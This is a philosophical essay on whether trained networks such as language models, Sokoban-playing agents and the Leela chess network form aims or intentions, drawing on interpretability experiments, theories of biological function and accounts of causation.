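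Predictions and aims differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A prediction should match the world, while an aim calls for changing the world to match it. Williams gives an example in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. If you believe there is beer in the fridge and find none, you should drop the belief, but if you intend to put beer there, you need to buy some.

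These examples depend on a standard for what counts as a mistake. If the shopping list says butter and a man brings home margarine, his wife can complain. It is less obvious that anything has gone wrong when a network with an active "rabbit" state writes "hare". Ruth Millikan argues that a state's function depends on its history, specifically on the effects that explain why systems came to have states of that kind. For a network, most of that history is its training.

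Millikan also argued that a state can have both directions of fit. A honeybee's dance shows where nectar is and also sends other bees there. She called such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and suggested that human intentions are among them. If you intend to go to town on Wednesday, the intention guides you there, but you also take it as a fact that you will be in town that day when you plan the rest of the week.

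The path channels in the Sokoban networks fit Millikan's description. They direct the network's pushes, and their activity falls when a path runs into a wall, so they also respond to whether the route is possible. If the "rabbit" features are similar, we can call them both a prediction and an aim. But we would still have to show that they direct the line as well as predict it.

### The argument that the model only forecasts

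*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that one way to ask whether language models have intentions is to ask whether they plan towards goals as they produce language. Knowing how a model was trained isn't enough by itself to answer that question. The paper is replying to a familiar argument, often summed up by calling the models "stochastic parrots", that they can't intend anything because training only teaches them to predict the next token.

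Williams points out that in the main phase of training, a model only assigns probabilities to the next token in texts that already exist. If a "rabbit" state forms while the model processes a finished poem, the state can only be a forecast, because it can't change how the poem ends. The same applies when a chatbot processes a long prompt before it starts its answer. Williams concludes that a single feature may be a forecast of the text in one context and direct what the model writes in another.

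If the text so far stops at the line break, the network's activations there are the same whether a person or the model will write the next line. So if the same state is a forecast when a person writes the line and an aim when the model does, the difference must lie in what happens to the model's output afterwards.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat representation mainly as a question about the language model, and dispositions to act mainly as a question about the chatbot, which companies build by sampling from the model repeatedly. One could then say that the model forecasts and the chatbot acts on the forecast.

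Someone who thinks the represented outcome is an aim can reply that a forecast can serve as one. Once the software adds the model's own tokens to the text, a forecast that the line will end in "rabbit" changes the words before the ending, and those words make "rabbit" more likely. The line then changes to match the forecast, as a shopper's purchases are chosen to match a shopping list.

This reply is too broad, because people can make self-fulfilling forecasts without aiming at the outcome. A saver who expects her bank to fail may withdraw her money, and if enough savers do this, the bank fails. Someone who expects a sleepless night may lie awake worrying about it. Neither acts to bring about the outcome. The saver would still want her money out even if withdrawals kept banks from failing.

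### How an aim changes the odds

The invented couplet shows what a settled target adds to a forecast. Before the next word, the chance that the line will end in "rabbit" is 60%. It rises to about 94% if the next word is "like" and falls to about 44% if it is anything else. A writer who picks words according to the overall forecast writes "like" 32% of the time, so the average chance of "rabbit" after the next word is

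0.32 × 0.94 + 0.68 × 0.44 = 0.60.

The forecast moves up or down with each word, but on average it stays where it was. Now suppose the writer has already settled on "rabbit" and picks words to suit it. This writer uses "like" half of the time, and a reader who doesn't know the plan will on average put the chance of "rabbit" at

0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.69.

Once the writer has settled on an ending, the line drifts towards it. We can see this only if we know which ending the writer chose, because over many lines the drifts towards "rabbit" and "habit" cancel out. Researchers therefore have to set the model's state themselves, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they injected "green" and the model ended most of its lines with that word.

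That experiment shows that the text follows the state, but it doesn't fully answer Anscombe's question of what changes when the two disagree. A language model's activations at a position never change once the model has computed them, so the "rabbit" state at the line break can't be corrected the way the detective corrects his list. Any correction would have to appear as a new state at a later position.

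In a better test, researchers would let the model form its "rabbit" state and then insert words that make "rabbit" an awkward ending. If the state is only a forecast, the model should replace it with a state for a more likely ending. If it is an aim, the model should at least sometimes write words that make "rabbit" fit again.

### Means, obstacles and giving up

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention as "choice with commitment", a phrase from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. It also lists several roles that the philosopher Michael Bratman gave intention. An agent that intends to do something has to work out how to do it, and does not adopt other intentions that conflict with it. The agent tracks whether its attempts are succeeding and believes that success is possible. It need not intend every side effect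 that it expects.

Someone with an aim has to work out how to achieve it and check whether their efforts are working. Someone who forecasts rain doesn't have to work out how to make it rain, or check whether they are succeeding. These differences suggest ways to tell an aim from a forecast.

Choosing suitable means is the weakest test of whether a language model is aiming at an outcome or only predicting it. The 14B Qwen3 model writes "an" because of an internal state that represents "accountant", but a system that only predicted text would do the same, since "an" is probably coming first if "accountant" is probably coming. Human writers choose words that lead to their endings, so a model that predicts human writing well will also produce words that lead to its endings.

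How a network responds to obstacles is more informative. The Sokoban networks reroute a box around a new wall, while Haiku kept writing when an injected word did not rhyme.

Ward and colleagues proposed a test based on the opposite situation, in which the outcome will happen without the model's help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) illustrates it with a user who tells GPT-4 that they are having a heart attack. GPT-4 tells the user to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 changes its advice when the user says that an ambulance is already on its way, then by this test GPT-4 intended the user to call one.

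The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids sometimes picked up a key when there was no door to open, which counts against the view that it was acting on an aim. The "-ight" feature in Gemma2 9B fits an aim better because it is inactive once the couplet has its rhyme, although a temporary memory would also lapse.

An agent should also give up when it can't succeed. The Sokoban networks usually do, by erasing a path that reaches a dead end. But the network that kept trying to put two boxes on the same target wasn't keeping track of whether it could succeed.

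A sceptic could say that a good enough predictor would pass all of these tests. Human authors work around obstacles, stop when they have finished and abandon lines that don't work, so a perfect predictor of human authors would write text that shows the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for tests based only on text. But such a predictor would need some way to keep a line on course for its ending, and once it was writing the line itself, that mechanism would function as an aim, even though the model acquired it by learning to predict.

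### Five marks of an intention

Williams's paper "Intention-like representations in language models?" compares two kinds of internal state with human intentions. He looks for five features:

- directive function, which means that the state guides behaviour towards an outcome
- distality, which means that the outcome can be some way off
- abstraction, which means that the intention can leave details open, like an intention to get a well-paid job
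- commitment, which means that the intention settles what to do and resists being reopened without good reason
- planning, which means that the intention leads to further intentions about means and rules out conflicting ones

One of Williams's candidates is the function vector. Todd and colleagues gave language models pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", and extracted a vector that helped cause the correct answers. When they added this vector while a model processed only the word "common", the model answered "rare". Williams's other candidate is the output feature, which pushes a model towards a particular output, as the "rabbit" feature does in the couplet.

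Both candidates do fairly well on distality and abstraction. The planned outcomes can be at least ten tokens away, and the vector for opposites works for any suitable word. On directive function, Williams distinguishes a state that has a certain effect from one that exists because it has that effect. The experiments support the claim that these states have the effect, but whether they exist because of it depends on how they arose in training.

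The couplet also provides the best evidence of planning. Williams suggests that the features for rhyming with "it" activate "rabbit" and "habit" as possible means to the rhyme. But "rabbit" is one way to rhyme, just as being a dentist is one way to have a well-paid job. It isn't a step towards the rhyme. The words that lead up to "rabbit", such as "like", are better examples of means, and the intervention on "like" is better evidence that the state guides those words.

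Williams thinks the model's states differ most from human intentions in commitment. At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and he thinks both influence the line. People often want incompatible things, but they don't normally intend them. Someone may want to visit both Denmark and Thailand, but won't intend to spend the same week in each. On this point, the model's states are more like desires than intentions.

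His interviewer suggests that random sampling of tokens may explain this, but it can't be the whole explanation. Haiku wrote the original couplet by always taking the most probable token, so the prompt led to the same line every time, yet both sets of features were still active. The network can produce a fixed output while representing more than one target internally.

The Sokoban networks come closer to commitment, because one of two competing paths suppresses the other and then guides the network over many moves. So Williams's finding that language models commit only weakly doesn't apply to all trained networks.

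In an abstract on his PhilPeople profile, Iwan Williams concludes that language models have states that resemble intentions in many ways but differ from human intentions in important respects. In the interview, he adds that the question of whether the models have intentions may not have a yes-or-no answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they consider it an open question whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. They think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive, but not decisive.

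### Whether behaviour has to come first

Researchers usually test for beliefs or intentions by choosing an internal state, listing what beliefs or intentions do, and checking the state against the list. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this is the wrong place to start, because it can't rule out other explanations unless researchers also observe how the system behaves in a wide range of situations.

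One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. The two states have almost the same effects in the courtroom, so to tell them apart we would have to see what the lawyer does elsewhere, such as when deciding whether to trust the client with money. A probe that detects "innocent" in one setting wouldn't reveal the difference.

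They also draw on an argument from neuroscience. Biologists studying weakly electric fish applied electrical signals to the whole fish and learned how it avoids interference from its neighbours. The biologists had to watch fish catch prey to realise that narrow signals mattered for hunting. That realisation led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede answer Williams by pointing out that people keep fallback plans. We often carry out one plan in a way that leaves another available, so the alternative affects what we do even though we are committed to the first. If "habit" is Haiku's fallback, its influence is compatible with a commitment to "rabbit".

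The results don't fit this very well. When Haiku wrote whole lines, more of them ended in "habit" than in "rabbit", so "habit" looks more like a rival than a fallback. Friedman and Duede could answer that a randomly chosen word sometimes makes "rabbit" hard to reach and forces the model to change its plan. To test this, researchers could suppress "habit" alone and check the words the model writes while "rabbit" is still easy to reach. A rival should affect those words as strongly as "rabbit" does, and a fallback should affect them much less.

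This test needs both behaviour and an intervention. Friedman and Duede are right that a single prompt can't show how a state works in general. But text alone can't show whether a model picks its ending first, just as it can't for the two writers of the invented couplet. Friedman and Duede argue that research on internal states should have a smaller role and that observed behaviour should guide it.

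### A checkmate the network doesn't play

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning sacrifice first, but the network plays a quiet move. The network also represents a later move in the winning line, and this representation is hard to classify as either a prediction or an intention. It would be a wrong prediction of what Leela will play, or an intention that Leela doesn't carry out even though nothing on the board prevents it.

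There is a better case for calling the state a prediction of the search that Leela learned to imitate. That search would nearly always have favoured the correct move in these puzzles, so the state matches the search better than the network's final output does.

The state also behaves somewhat like a desire. In one puzzle, representing the later move still made the network more likely to choose the sacrifice, although it did not choose it, much as a desire for cake can still tempt someone who has decided not to eat any.

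A chess player would probably describe the state as working out what would follow from a possible move. A player who thinks "if I sacrifice here, I can give checkmate there" is not yet predicting or intending the checkmate. A line of play also includes the opponent's replies, which the player can consider but can't intend. This description seems to fit Leela best, since the represented checkmate affects the score of a move that the network may or may not choose.

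Language models can show a similar gap between representing a goal and acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models often represent what a person was trying to achieve with a message but respond only to its literal content. The intent is readable several layers before it drives the output, and steering can make the model act on it. But the goal here is the user's, so a model that represents it has an accurate description of the user. The model has anything like the corresponding aim only if it also helps the user.

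Researchers could make an ineffective state in Leela effective without supplying a new target. When they made the network less cautious, it played many of the forgotten sacrifices, although its middle layers changed little. The network apparently represented much the same winning line whether or not it went on to play it. In that case, the line became an aim because of the weight that later computation gave it, not because of anything in the representation itself.

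## What training selects for

Leela's later layers learned in training how much weight to give a winning line, which suggests a second way to naturalise purpose. We could say that a thing is for whatever effect explains its presence, whereas anticipatory teleology is based on what a state represents and guides. Biologists take the first approach when they say that hearts are for pumping blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most people consider such notions impossible to eliminate from modern biology because they help to explain so much.

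### Being there because of an effect

The philosopher Larry Wright put this idea into a short formula in the 1970s, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, discusses. The function of X is Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z results from X being there.

The formula separates functions from accidental benefits. The heart also makes a sound that doctors find useful, but we don't have hearts because of that sound.

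One objection is that Wright's formula gives functions to things that don't seem to have any. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream, and the water would wash the small rock away if it didn't. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, so holding up the larger rock is its function under the formula.

The selected-effects account avoids this result by requiring a history of selection. In Millikan's version, only something that belongs to a line of copies can have a function. The function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that explains, through natural selection, why hearts exist now. The rock has no ancestors, so it has no function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, criticise this account but call it the most widely accepted of those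 that derive functions from a thing's history. One objection is that a new trait has no function until selection has acted on it over generations, even if it helps the organism survive from the start. *Rethinking Biological Functions* illustrates this objection with bacteria.

Millikan's version also fits networks badly, because training adjusts a single network, so a feature inside it has no ancestors. Nicholas Shea avoids this problem by treating natural selection and learning from feedback as separate sources of function. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies the idea to neural networks, where training preserves weight combinations that have the right effects and changes those that have the wrong ones.

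*Models don't get reward* points out that the comparison with selection is limited, because gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights, doesn't pick the best network from all possible ones. Training is less likely to reach a solution that works well if slightly less competent versions of it do very badly. A network may therefore have a feature partly because training could reach it easily, not only because of what the feature does.

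### What links "rabbit" to "like"

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is the event that sets off an effect, and a structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that the trigger has that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

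In the carrot couplet, the active "rabbit" features at the line break helped trigger "like". The structuring cause was the training that had connected those features to words such as "like". That connection presumably grew because the features tended to be active when a line was going to end in "rabbit", and such lines often contained a comparison. If the features had been active before some other ending, training would have connected them to different words. What the features stood for is then part of why they have the effects they do, which helps answer the objection that "rabbit" is only our label for some numbers.

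Butlin explains Dretske's theory using the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A visual state came to cause pecking because, while the bird was learning, it was correlated with red pellets, and the pellets tasted good. Some critics accept the distinction between triggering and structuring causes but deny that what a state means is ever the structuring cause.

### How a later error changes an earlier computation

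Haiku's "rabbit" features are active at the line break, where the next token is "His". Training can produce a state like this, whose main use comes several words later, because the loss adds up the model's next-token prediction errors at every position, and the network uses the same weights at all of them.

Consider a text with two positions. Let θ₁ be the weights as the network uses them at position 1, and θ₂ the same weights at position 2. The loss is

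L = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₁, θ₂).

L₁ is the error in the prediction made at position 1, and L₂ is the error in the prediction made at position 2. L₂ depends on θ₁ as well as θ₂, because attention lets position 2 use activations that the network computed at position 1. The gradient, which measures how the loss changes as the weights change, is therefore

∂L₁/∂θ₁ + ∂L₂/∂θ₁ + ∂L₂/∂θ₂.

Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. The term ∂L₂/∂θ₁ changes the computation at position 1 in whatever way improves the prediction at position 2.

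Suppose that making a feature slightly stronger at position 1 raises L₁ by 0.1, because the feature uses capacity that would have helped with the immediate prediction. The same change lowers L₂ by 0.3. The total loss falls by 0.2, so training strengthens the feature. Without the term ∂L₂/∂θ₁, only the increase of 0.1 would count, and training would weaken the feature. In a longer text, the gradient for the computation at each position includes a term like this from every later position.

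An error at position 2 of one text changes the weights, and the new weights change what the network computes at position 1 of the next text, so no later event causes an earlier one. Wright's formula doesn't require backward causation either, because the effects that explain why a thing is there are effects that it, or others like it, had in the past.

### Preparing for later words

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) studied how much this term matters in practice. They distinguished two explanations for why activations at one position are useful at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to be useful later.

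This is close to Wright's distinction between a function and a lucky benefit. Godfrey-Smith gives a biological example from Richard Levins. Fruit flies grow faster in warm places but end up smaller. This helps one Middle Eastern population, because the cool places there are dry and larger flies are less likely to dry out. But the flies' metabolism makes the effect inevitable, and it harms flies around Puerto Rico, where the warm places are the dry ones. Godfrey-Smith concludes that adjusting the flies' size to the humidity is not a function of their metabolism, even where it helps. A breadcrumb is useful later in the same accidental way.

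To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically", leaving out every term that connects a computation to a later error. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but its training never rewards preparing for later ones. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch, and has to output

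- xₙ, if the switch is off
- sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if the switch is on.

The value sin(10xₙ) is not useful at position n, but it may be needed at any of the next ten positions. The transformer has only two layers, so computing each sine in advance is much easier than computing ten at once.

Ordinary training produced exactly this strategy. Probes could read sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer, and the ten earlier sines after the second. This happened even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the prepared values were never used. Adjusted for how often the switch was on, the ordinary models' losses were between 0.003 and 0.096, and the myopic models' losses were between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always answers zero would have a loss of 1.26.

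Ordinary text gave a very different result. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch and compared their losses:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current prediction, with past activations from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that benefit without being trained to prepare for later words. A model free to concentrate on the current prediction had a loss only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later words did little harm to the ordinary model's current predictions. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do.

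They also fine-tuned the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. These models had already gone through ordinary training, so the gap partly reflects how well each one adapted to myopic training. The trend still fits *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which later found that larger Qwen3 models plan more.

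An average over ordinary text can also hide pre-caching that matters only in a few places. Most words don't depend on a decision about how the sentence will end, and couplets are rare. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude from the contrast between their grammar and path-finding tasks that models look beyond the next token when the task requires it, although their measure can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

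The distinction also divides the examples of planning in language models. Representing "accountant" helps a model predict "an" immediately, so even a myopic model could learn to do it. The "rabbit" features are harder to explain as breadcrumbs, because representing the line's ending probably helps little in predicting "His". Researchers could test this by training a model myopically on poetry and checking whether it represents rhyme words at the line break.

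### Predicting an ending that already exists

If training kept the "rabbit" features because they helped with later words, we still need to know how they helped. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, stress that a language model reads its own output when in use, whereas in pretraining it reads the true next token after every prediction, however wrong the prediction was. This is called teacher forcing. If the model expects "and" where a poem says "like", it still makes its next prediction from "like".

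A state for "rabbit" can therefore reduce the loss by improving the forecasts of "like" and "rabbit", but not by making the line end in "rabbit", because the line already has an ending. The invented couplet shows how much this matters. There, "like" is the next word in 32% of lines. If q is the probability the model gives it, the average loss at that position is

−0.32 log q − 0.68 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.32. Now suppose the model writes the lines itself and earns one point whenever a line ends in "rabbit". This happens in 94% of lines that continue with "like" and 44% of the others, so the average score is

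0.94q + 0.44(1 − q) = 0.44 + 0.50q.

The score rises with q until q reaches 1. Pretraining teaches the model how often "like" occurs, while the reward makes "like" more probable because of what it leads to.

Bachmann and Nagarajan show that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to look ahead. In their task, several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is difficult. After that, each node has a single onward connection, so a model that can see the correct path so far only has to look up the next node. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

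The researchers trained several models, including GPT-2 large, on up to 200,000 of these graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right path about as often as random guessing would. When they were given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

This happens because of the gradient. Training on the errors at later nodes could have led the network to work back from the goal before writing the first step. But once the shortcut makes those nodes easy to predict, their errors are close to zero, and the gradient terms that connect them to earlier computation almost vanish. The network then has to learn the first step from that step's error alone. When the researchers had models write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even models trained from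 scratch could learn the task. Hiding the correct path during training and having the model predict every node at once also worked on some of the easier graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same problem, because a writer may need to settle a backstory before introducing the conflict that depends on it. But the failure isn't universal. The models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained in the standard way solved most of their short path problems.

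### Learning from a search and from results

Butlin argues that pretraining can't make a system an agent. His example of a non-agent is AlexNet, a network that labels images. It has internal states that correlate with pictures of pandas, and these states cause it to answer "panda" because training connected them to that label. This meets Dretske's conditions for action, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin thinks it lacks instrumental value. He thinks a system acts only if it learned to produce outputs because of what they made possible later, which requires its outputs to affect its later inputs during training.

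Reinforcement learning meets this condition. In Q-learning, one common method, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns no reward itself gains value if it leads to a situation from which reward can be reached, and over many attempts the credit passes back along the sequence. Other methods do this differently, but Butlin argues that they are sensitive to the same relationship.

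The Sokoban networks clearly meet Butlin's condition. Each push changes the board the network receives next, and a step that moves a box out of a corridor carries a small penalty and helps only later. Training presumably produced the path channels because the routes they held led to solved levels. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment may be capable of acting for reasons. It is less clear that the Sokoban networks search in this way, since researchers haven't found a point at which they compare whole plans.

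Leela is harder to classify. Sandmann and colleagues describe how its training positions come from games in which a Leela network guides a search and the search picks the moves. The policy head learns to match how often the search visited each move, and the value head learns to predict who won. So training makes a sacrifice more probable because the search favoured it, not because playing it won the game.

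Butlin discusses systems that learn to copy an agent's behaviour in this way and concludes that they aren't agents. The original agent learned from the consequences of what it did, but the copy learned only to match a list of correct answers. This seems to exclude Leela's policy head. However, the search uses a Leela network to suggest and evaluate moves, the resulting games provide new training data, and their results affect later evaluations. The whole process of self-play is sensitive to consequences, even if a network that learns from another network's games is only copying. We can't clearly apply Butlin's account until we decide whether we are asking about the whole process or the single network.

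It is also doubtful that a network's history alone should decide whether it is acting. Suppose researchers trained a copy of a Sokoban network that ended up with exactly the same weights. The copy would reroute boxes around the same walls and respond identically to every intervention, but on Butlin's view only the original would be acting. He accepts a similar conclusion about "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. He says it would not immediately be an agent.

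Godfrey-Smith argues that Wright's concept of function is one of two legitimate ones, which offers a better way to describe the two networks. The other is Robert Cummins's, which defines a part's function as its contribution to something the whole system can do, however the part came to be there. The original and the copy have the same functions in Cummins's sense but may have different ones in Wright's. Interventions on a trained network reveal functions in Cummins's sense. They show that the "rabbit" features direct the line, regardless of why training kept them.

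A function in Wright's sense can also differ from a goal. Okasha discusses Wright's example of plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. Wright thought the function of this behaviour was to maintain their oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. Similarly, the function of the "rabbit" features might be to improve predictions, and they might still give the model a goal when it writes. Leela and the Sokoban networks have a stronger claim to purpose, based on their training history, than a model with only pretraining, but they aren't the only candidates.

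### Language models that learn from their own writing

Most chatbots are trained further after pretraining. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write responses people rated highly. In this phase the model reads its own tokens as it writes, and the score covers the complete response. An early word can become more probable because the response it led to scored well, as "like" did when a line earned a point for ending in "rabbit".

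Butlin says that a system becomes an agent gradually, as reinforcement learning explains more of what it does, and that it remains one after its weights are fixed. A chatbot may then act as an agent more in some of its outputs than in others. For example, reinforcement learning might explain much of how it works through a problem, while pretraining might explain almost all of how it rhymes.

The couplet experiments on Haiku don't show which stage of training produced the "rabbit" mechanism. The coding study of Gemma-2-2B suggests that some planning comes from pretraining, since the base model could already solve about half of the planned tasks. Instruction tuning can include both examples to imitate and rewards, so the improvement on the other tasks may not have come from reinforcement. A better experiment would train one copy of a model to imitate couplets and reward another for couplets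 it wrote itself. If reward strengthened the planned ending's influence on earlier words more than imitation did, that influence would be there because it brought about the endings.

*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* argues that the name of the training method can't settle whether a trained network acts for a purpose. Reinforcement learning is another process that updates weights, and calling the networks it produces "agents" assumes what researchers should be trying to find out. The post recommends the neutral term "policy".

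On Butlin's account, whether a chatbot is an agent depends on what counts as one output. He denies that a system is an agent if it only learns which of several options brings the most reward, because its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. If a whole response is one output, a chatbot that writes one answer and receives one score is in much the same position. If each token is an output, the model has learned to make choices that affect its later ones. Tokens seem the right unit for a planned rhyme, since the plan is about how earlier words lead to later ones. The choice of unit matters less for models that learn by running code and reading the results, because what they read next depends on what they did.

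## Whether the target is a cause or a summary of smaller causes

A network's weights and input determine every number it computes, regardless of how it got those weights. A sceptic can therefore accept all the experiments on the carrot couplet and still deny that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "like" because it was aiming for "rabbit". The multiplications were enough to produce the word, so the sceptic sees no need for a target as an additional cause.

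Philosophers call this the exclusion argument. Jaegwon Kim made it famous as a challenge to the idea that mental states cause behaviour. Applied to the couplet, it runs:

1. The activations at the line break, the weights and the text were enough to produce "like".
2. If something is enough to produce an effect, nothing separate from it also causes the effect, unless the effect has two independent causes, as when two bullets hit a man at once.
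3. "Like" did not have two independent causes.
4. So a target separate from the activations did not cause "like".

The obvious reply is that the target isn't separate from the activations. Suppose h is the list of numbers at the line break in one layer. We can write it as

h = r + zv,

where v is the direction for "rabbit", z is how active that direction is, and r is everything else. This is the same list written in another way. Changing z changes h, so the two can't compete to be the cause. Kim himself accepted that a mental state would keep its causal powers if it turned out to be nothing more than a physical state.

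That reply is too easy, because we could split h in endless other ways, and most of them would give directions that represent nothing. The sceptic can fairly ask why the "rabbit" direction deserves a mention when a random one doesn't. So we need to know which description of the activations identifies what made the difference.

### Changing the target and nothing else

The philosopher James Woodward proposed a test for causes that suits these experiments. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one, so the reading isn't a cause of the storm. A probe that reads a rhyme word from a network's activations may likewise be detecting something that predicts the network's output without causing it.

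To swap "rabbit" for "green", researchers replace h with

h′ = h − av₁ + bv₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the directions for the two words, and a and b set the strength. The weights, the text so far and the rest of h stay as they were, and the model then continues normally. When Lindsey and colleagues did this in Haiku, most of the lines ended in "green". By Woodward's test, the state at the line break is a cause of the line's ending.

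The sceptic may object that the researchers didn't hold everything else fixed, because they also changed the individual activations. Michael Baumgartner has raised this objection to using Woodward's test for mental causes. Woodward answers that the test requires us to hold fixed only the things that could vary independently of the supposed cause. Nobody could change the "rabbit" state without changing the activations that make it up, just as nobody could change a triangle's area without changing any of its sides.

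A more practical worry is that any large disturbance might change the output. Ma and Rui checked for this by replacing the activation at the last word of the first line with zeros, or with an activation from an unrelated sentence, instead of one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, the new rhyme then almost never appeared. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, boosting the features for an upcoming noun made "an" more likely, but boosting random features did not.

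Bush and colleagues ran a clear test of this kind in Sokoban. They built 200 levels in which pushing a box onto the nearest target would seal a corridor. Without intervention, the network made that mistake every time. They then added an arrow to the network's memory that represented the player stepping into the corridor later. The arrow contained no instruction about the box, but the network now moved the box aside and solved levels it had always failed. This worked very well in layer 2, where adding an arrow for the box itself did no better than adding a random direction. Changing the network's representation of a later step therefore changed an earlier step on the same board.

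### How much detail belongs in the cause

Woodward's test still allows many descriptions of the same cause. Changing the whole list h would also change the line, so the sceptic could say that h is the real cause and "rabbit" is only a rough summary of it.

In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson one, so "scarlet" includes detail that made no difference. "Coloured" leaves out too much, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle. Yablo says a cause should be proportional to its effect, and by this standard the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red.

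The complete list of activations, like "scarlet", is too specific. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" into different poems, many of the lines ended in "green" even though the other activations differed from poem to poem, so we don't need every number at the line break to explain those endings. But "some word that rhymes with 'grab it'" is too general to explain why the model wrote "like", since it wrote "a powerful" when it was heading for "habit", which also rhymes.

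The best description also depends on the effect we want to explain. A model that writes "an accountant" has a state for "accountant", which is the right level of detail for explaining the noun. But "architect" would also have required "an", so the proportional cause of "an" is that the coming word starts with a vowel sound. Similarly, "rabbit" may be too specific to explain "like", since perhaps any hungry animal would have led the model to write a comparison. Researchers could test this by injecting other animals at the line break and checking whether the model still writes "like".

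*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that the features for the coming noun carried only a small share of the total influence on "an". Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest came from features that promote an article of either kind. Those features explain why the model wrote an article, but not why it wrote "an" rather than "a", so the noun features' small share needn't count against the target as a cause.

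We choose to ask why the model wrote "an" rather than "a", but the network determines which changes would have altered that output. Proportionality therefore depends on more than which explanations people find useful. The remaining disagreement is about causation in general. Someone who thinks a cause must physically produce its effect will say that only the individual multiplications do that. By the same reasoning, the temperature of a gas doesn't cause a balloon to expand, because the molecules do all the pushing. This argument therefore gives no special reason to doubt that a network's targets are causes.

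### The target as a constraint

A target can also narrow the range of acceptable continuations without determining which one the model writes, and we could call such a state a constraint. The state for "green", for example, doesn't determine the earlier words in the line. Haiku mentioned a youthful farmer in one line ending in "green" and a garden in another.

Probability theory makes this precise. If g is the planned ending, then

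p(next | past, g) = p(next | past) × p(g | past, next) / p(g | past).

The first term on the right is the next word's probability without a settled ending. The fraction measures how much the word raises or lowers the chance of reaching g. In the invented couplet, "like" had a probability of 0.32 and raised the chance of "rabbit" from 0.60 to 0.94. Once the writer has settled on "rabbit", the probability of "like" becomes 0.32 × 0.94/0.60, or about 0.50. The probability of any word that made "rabbit" impossible would drop to zero, and all the others would remain possible.

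A rhyme sound constrains a line more loosely than a specific word does. When Maar and colleagues steered a model towards "-ight", it could end the line with "light" or "night", and many different lines could lead to either word. In the Qwen3 models, the constraint seems to act mainly near the end of the line.

Nothing in these networks requires constraint to be a separate kind of causation, as some philosophers think it is. Alicia Juarrero, for example, argues that constraints don't act the way pushes and collisions do. But the "green" state consists of numbers computed at the line break, and it affects later words through attention and multiplication, exactly as a state that fixed a single word would. "Constraint" describes the pattern of its effects, which cover a range of possible words.

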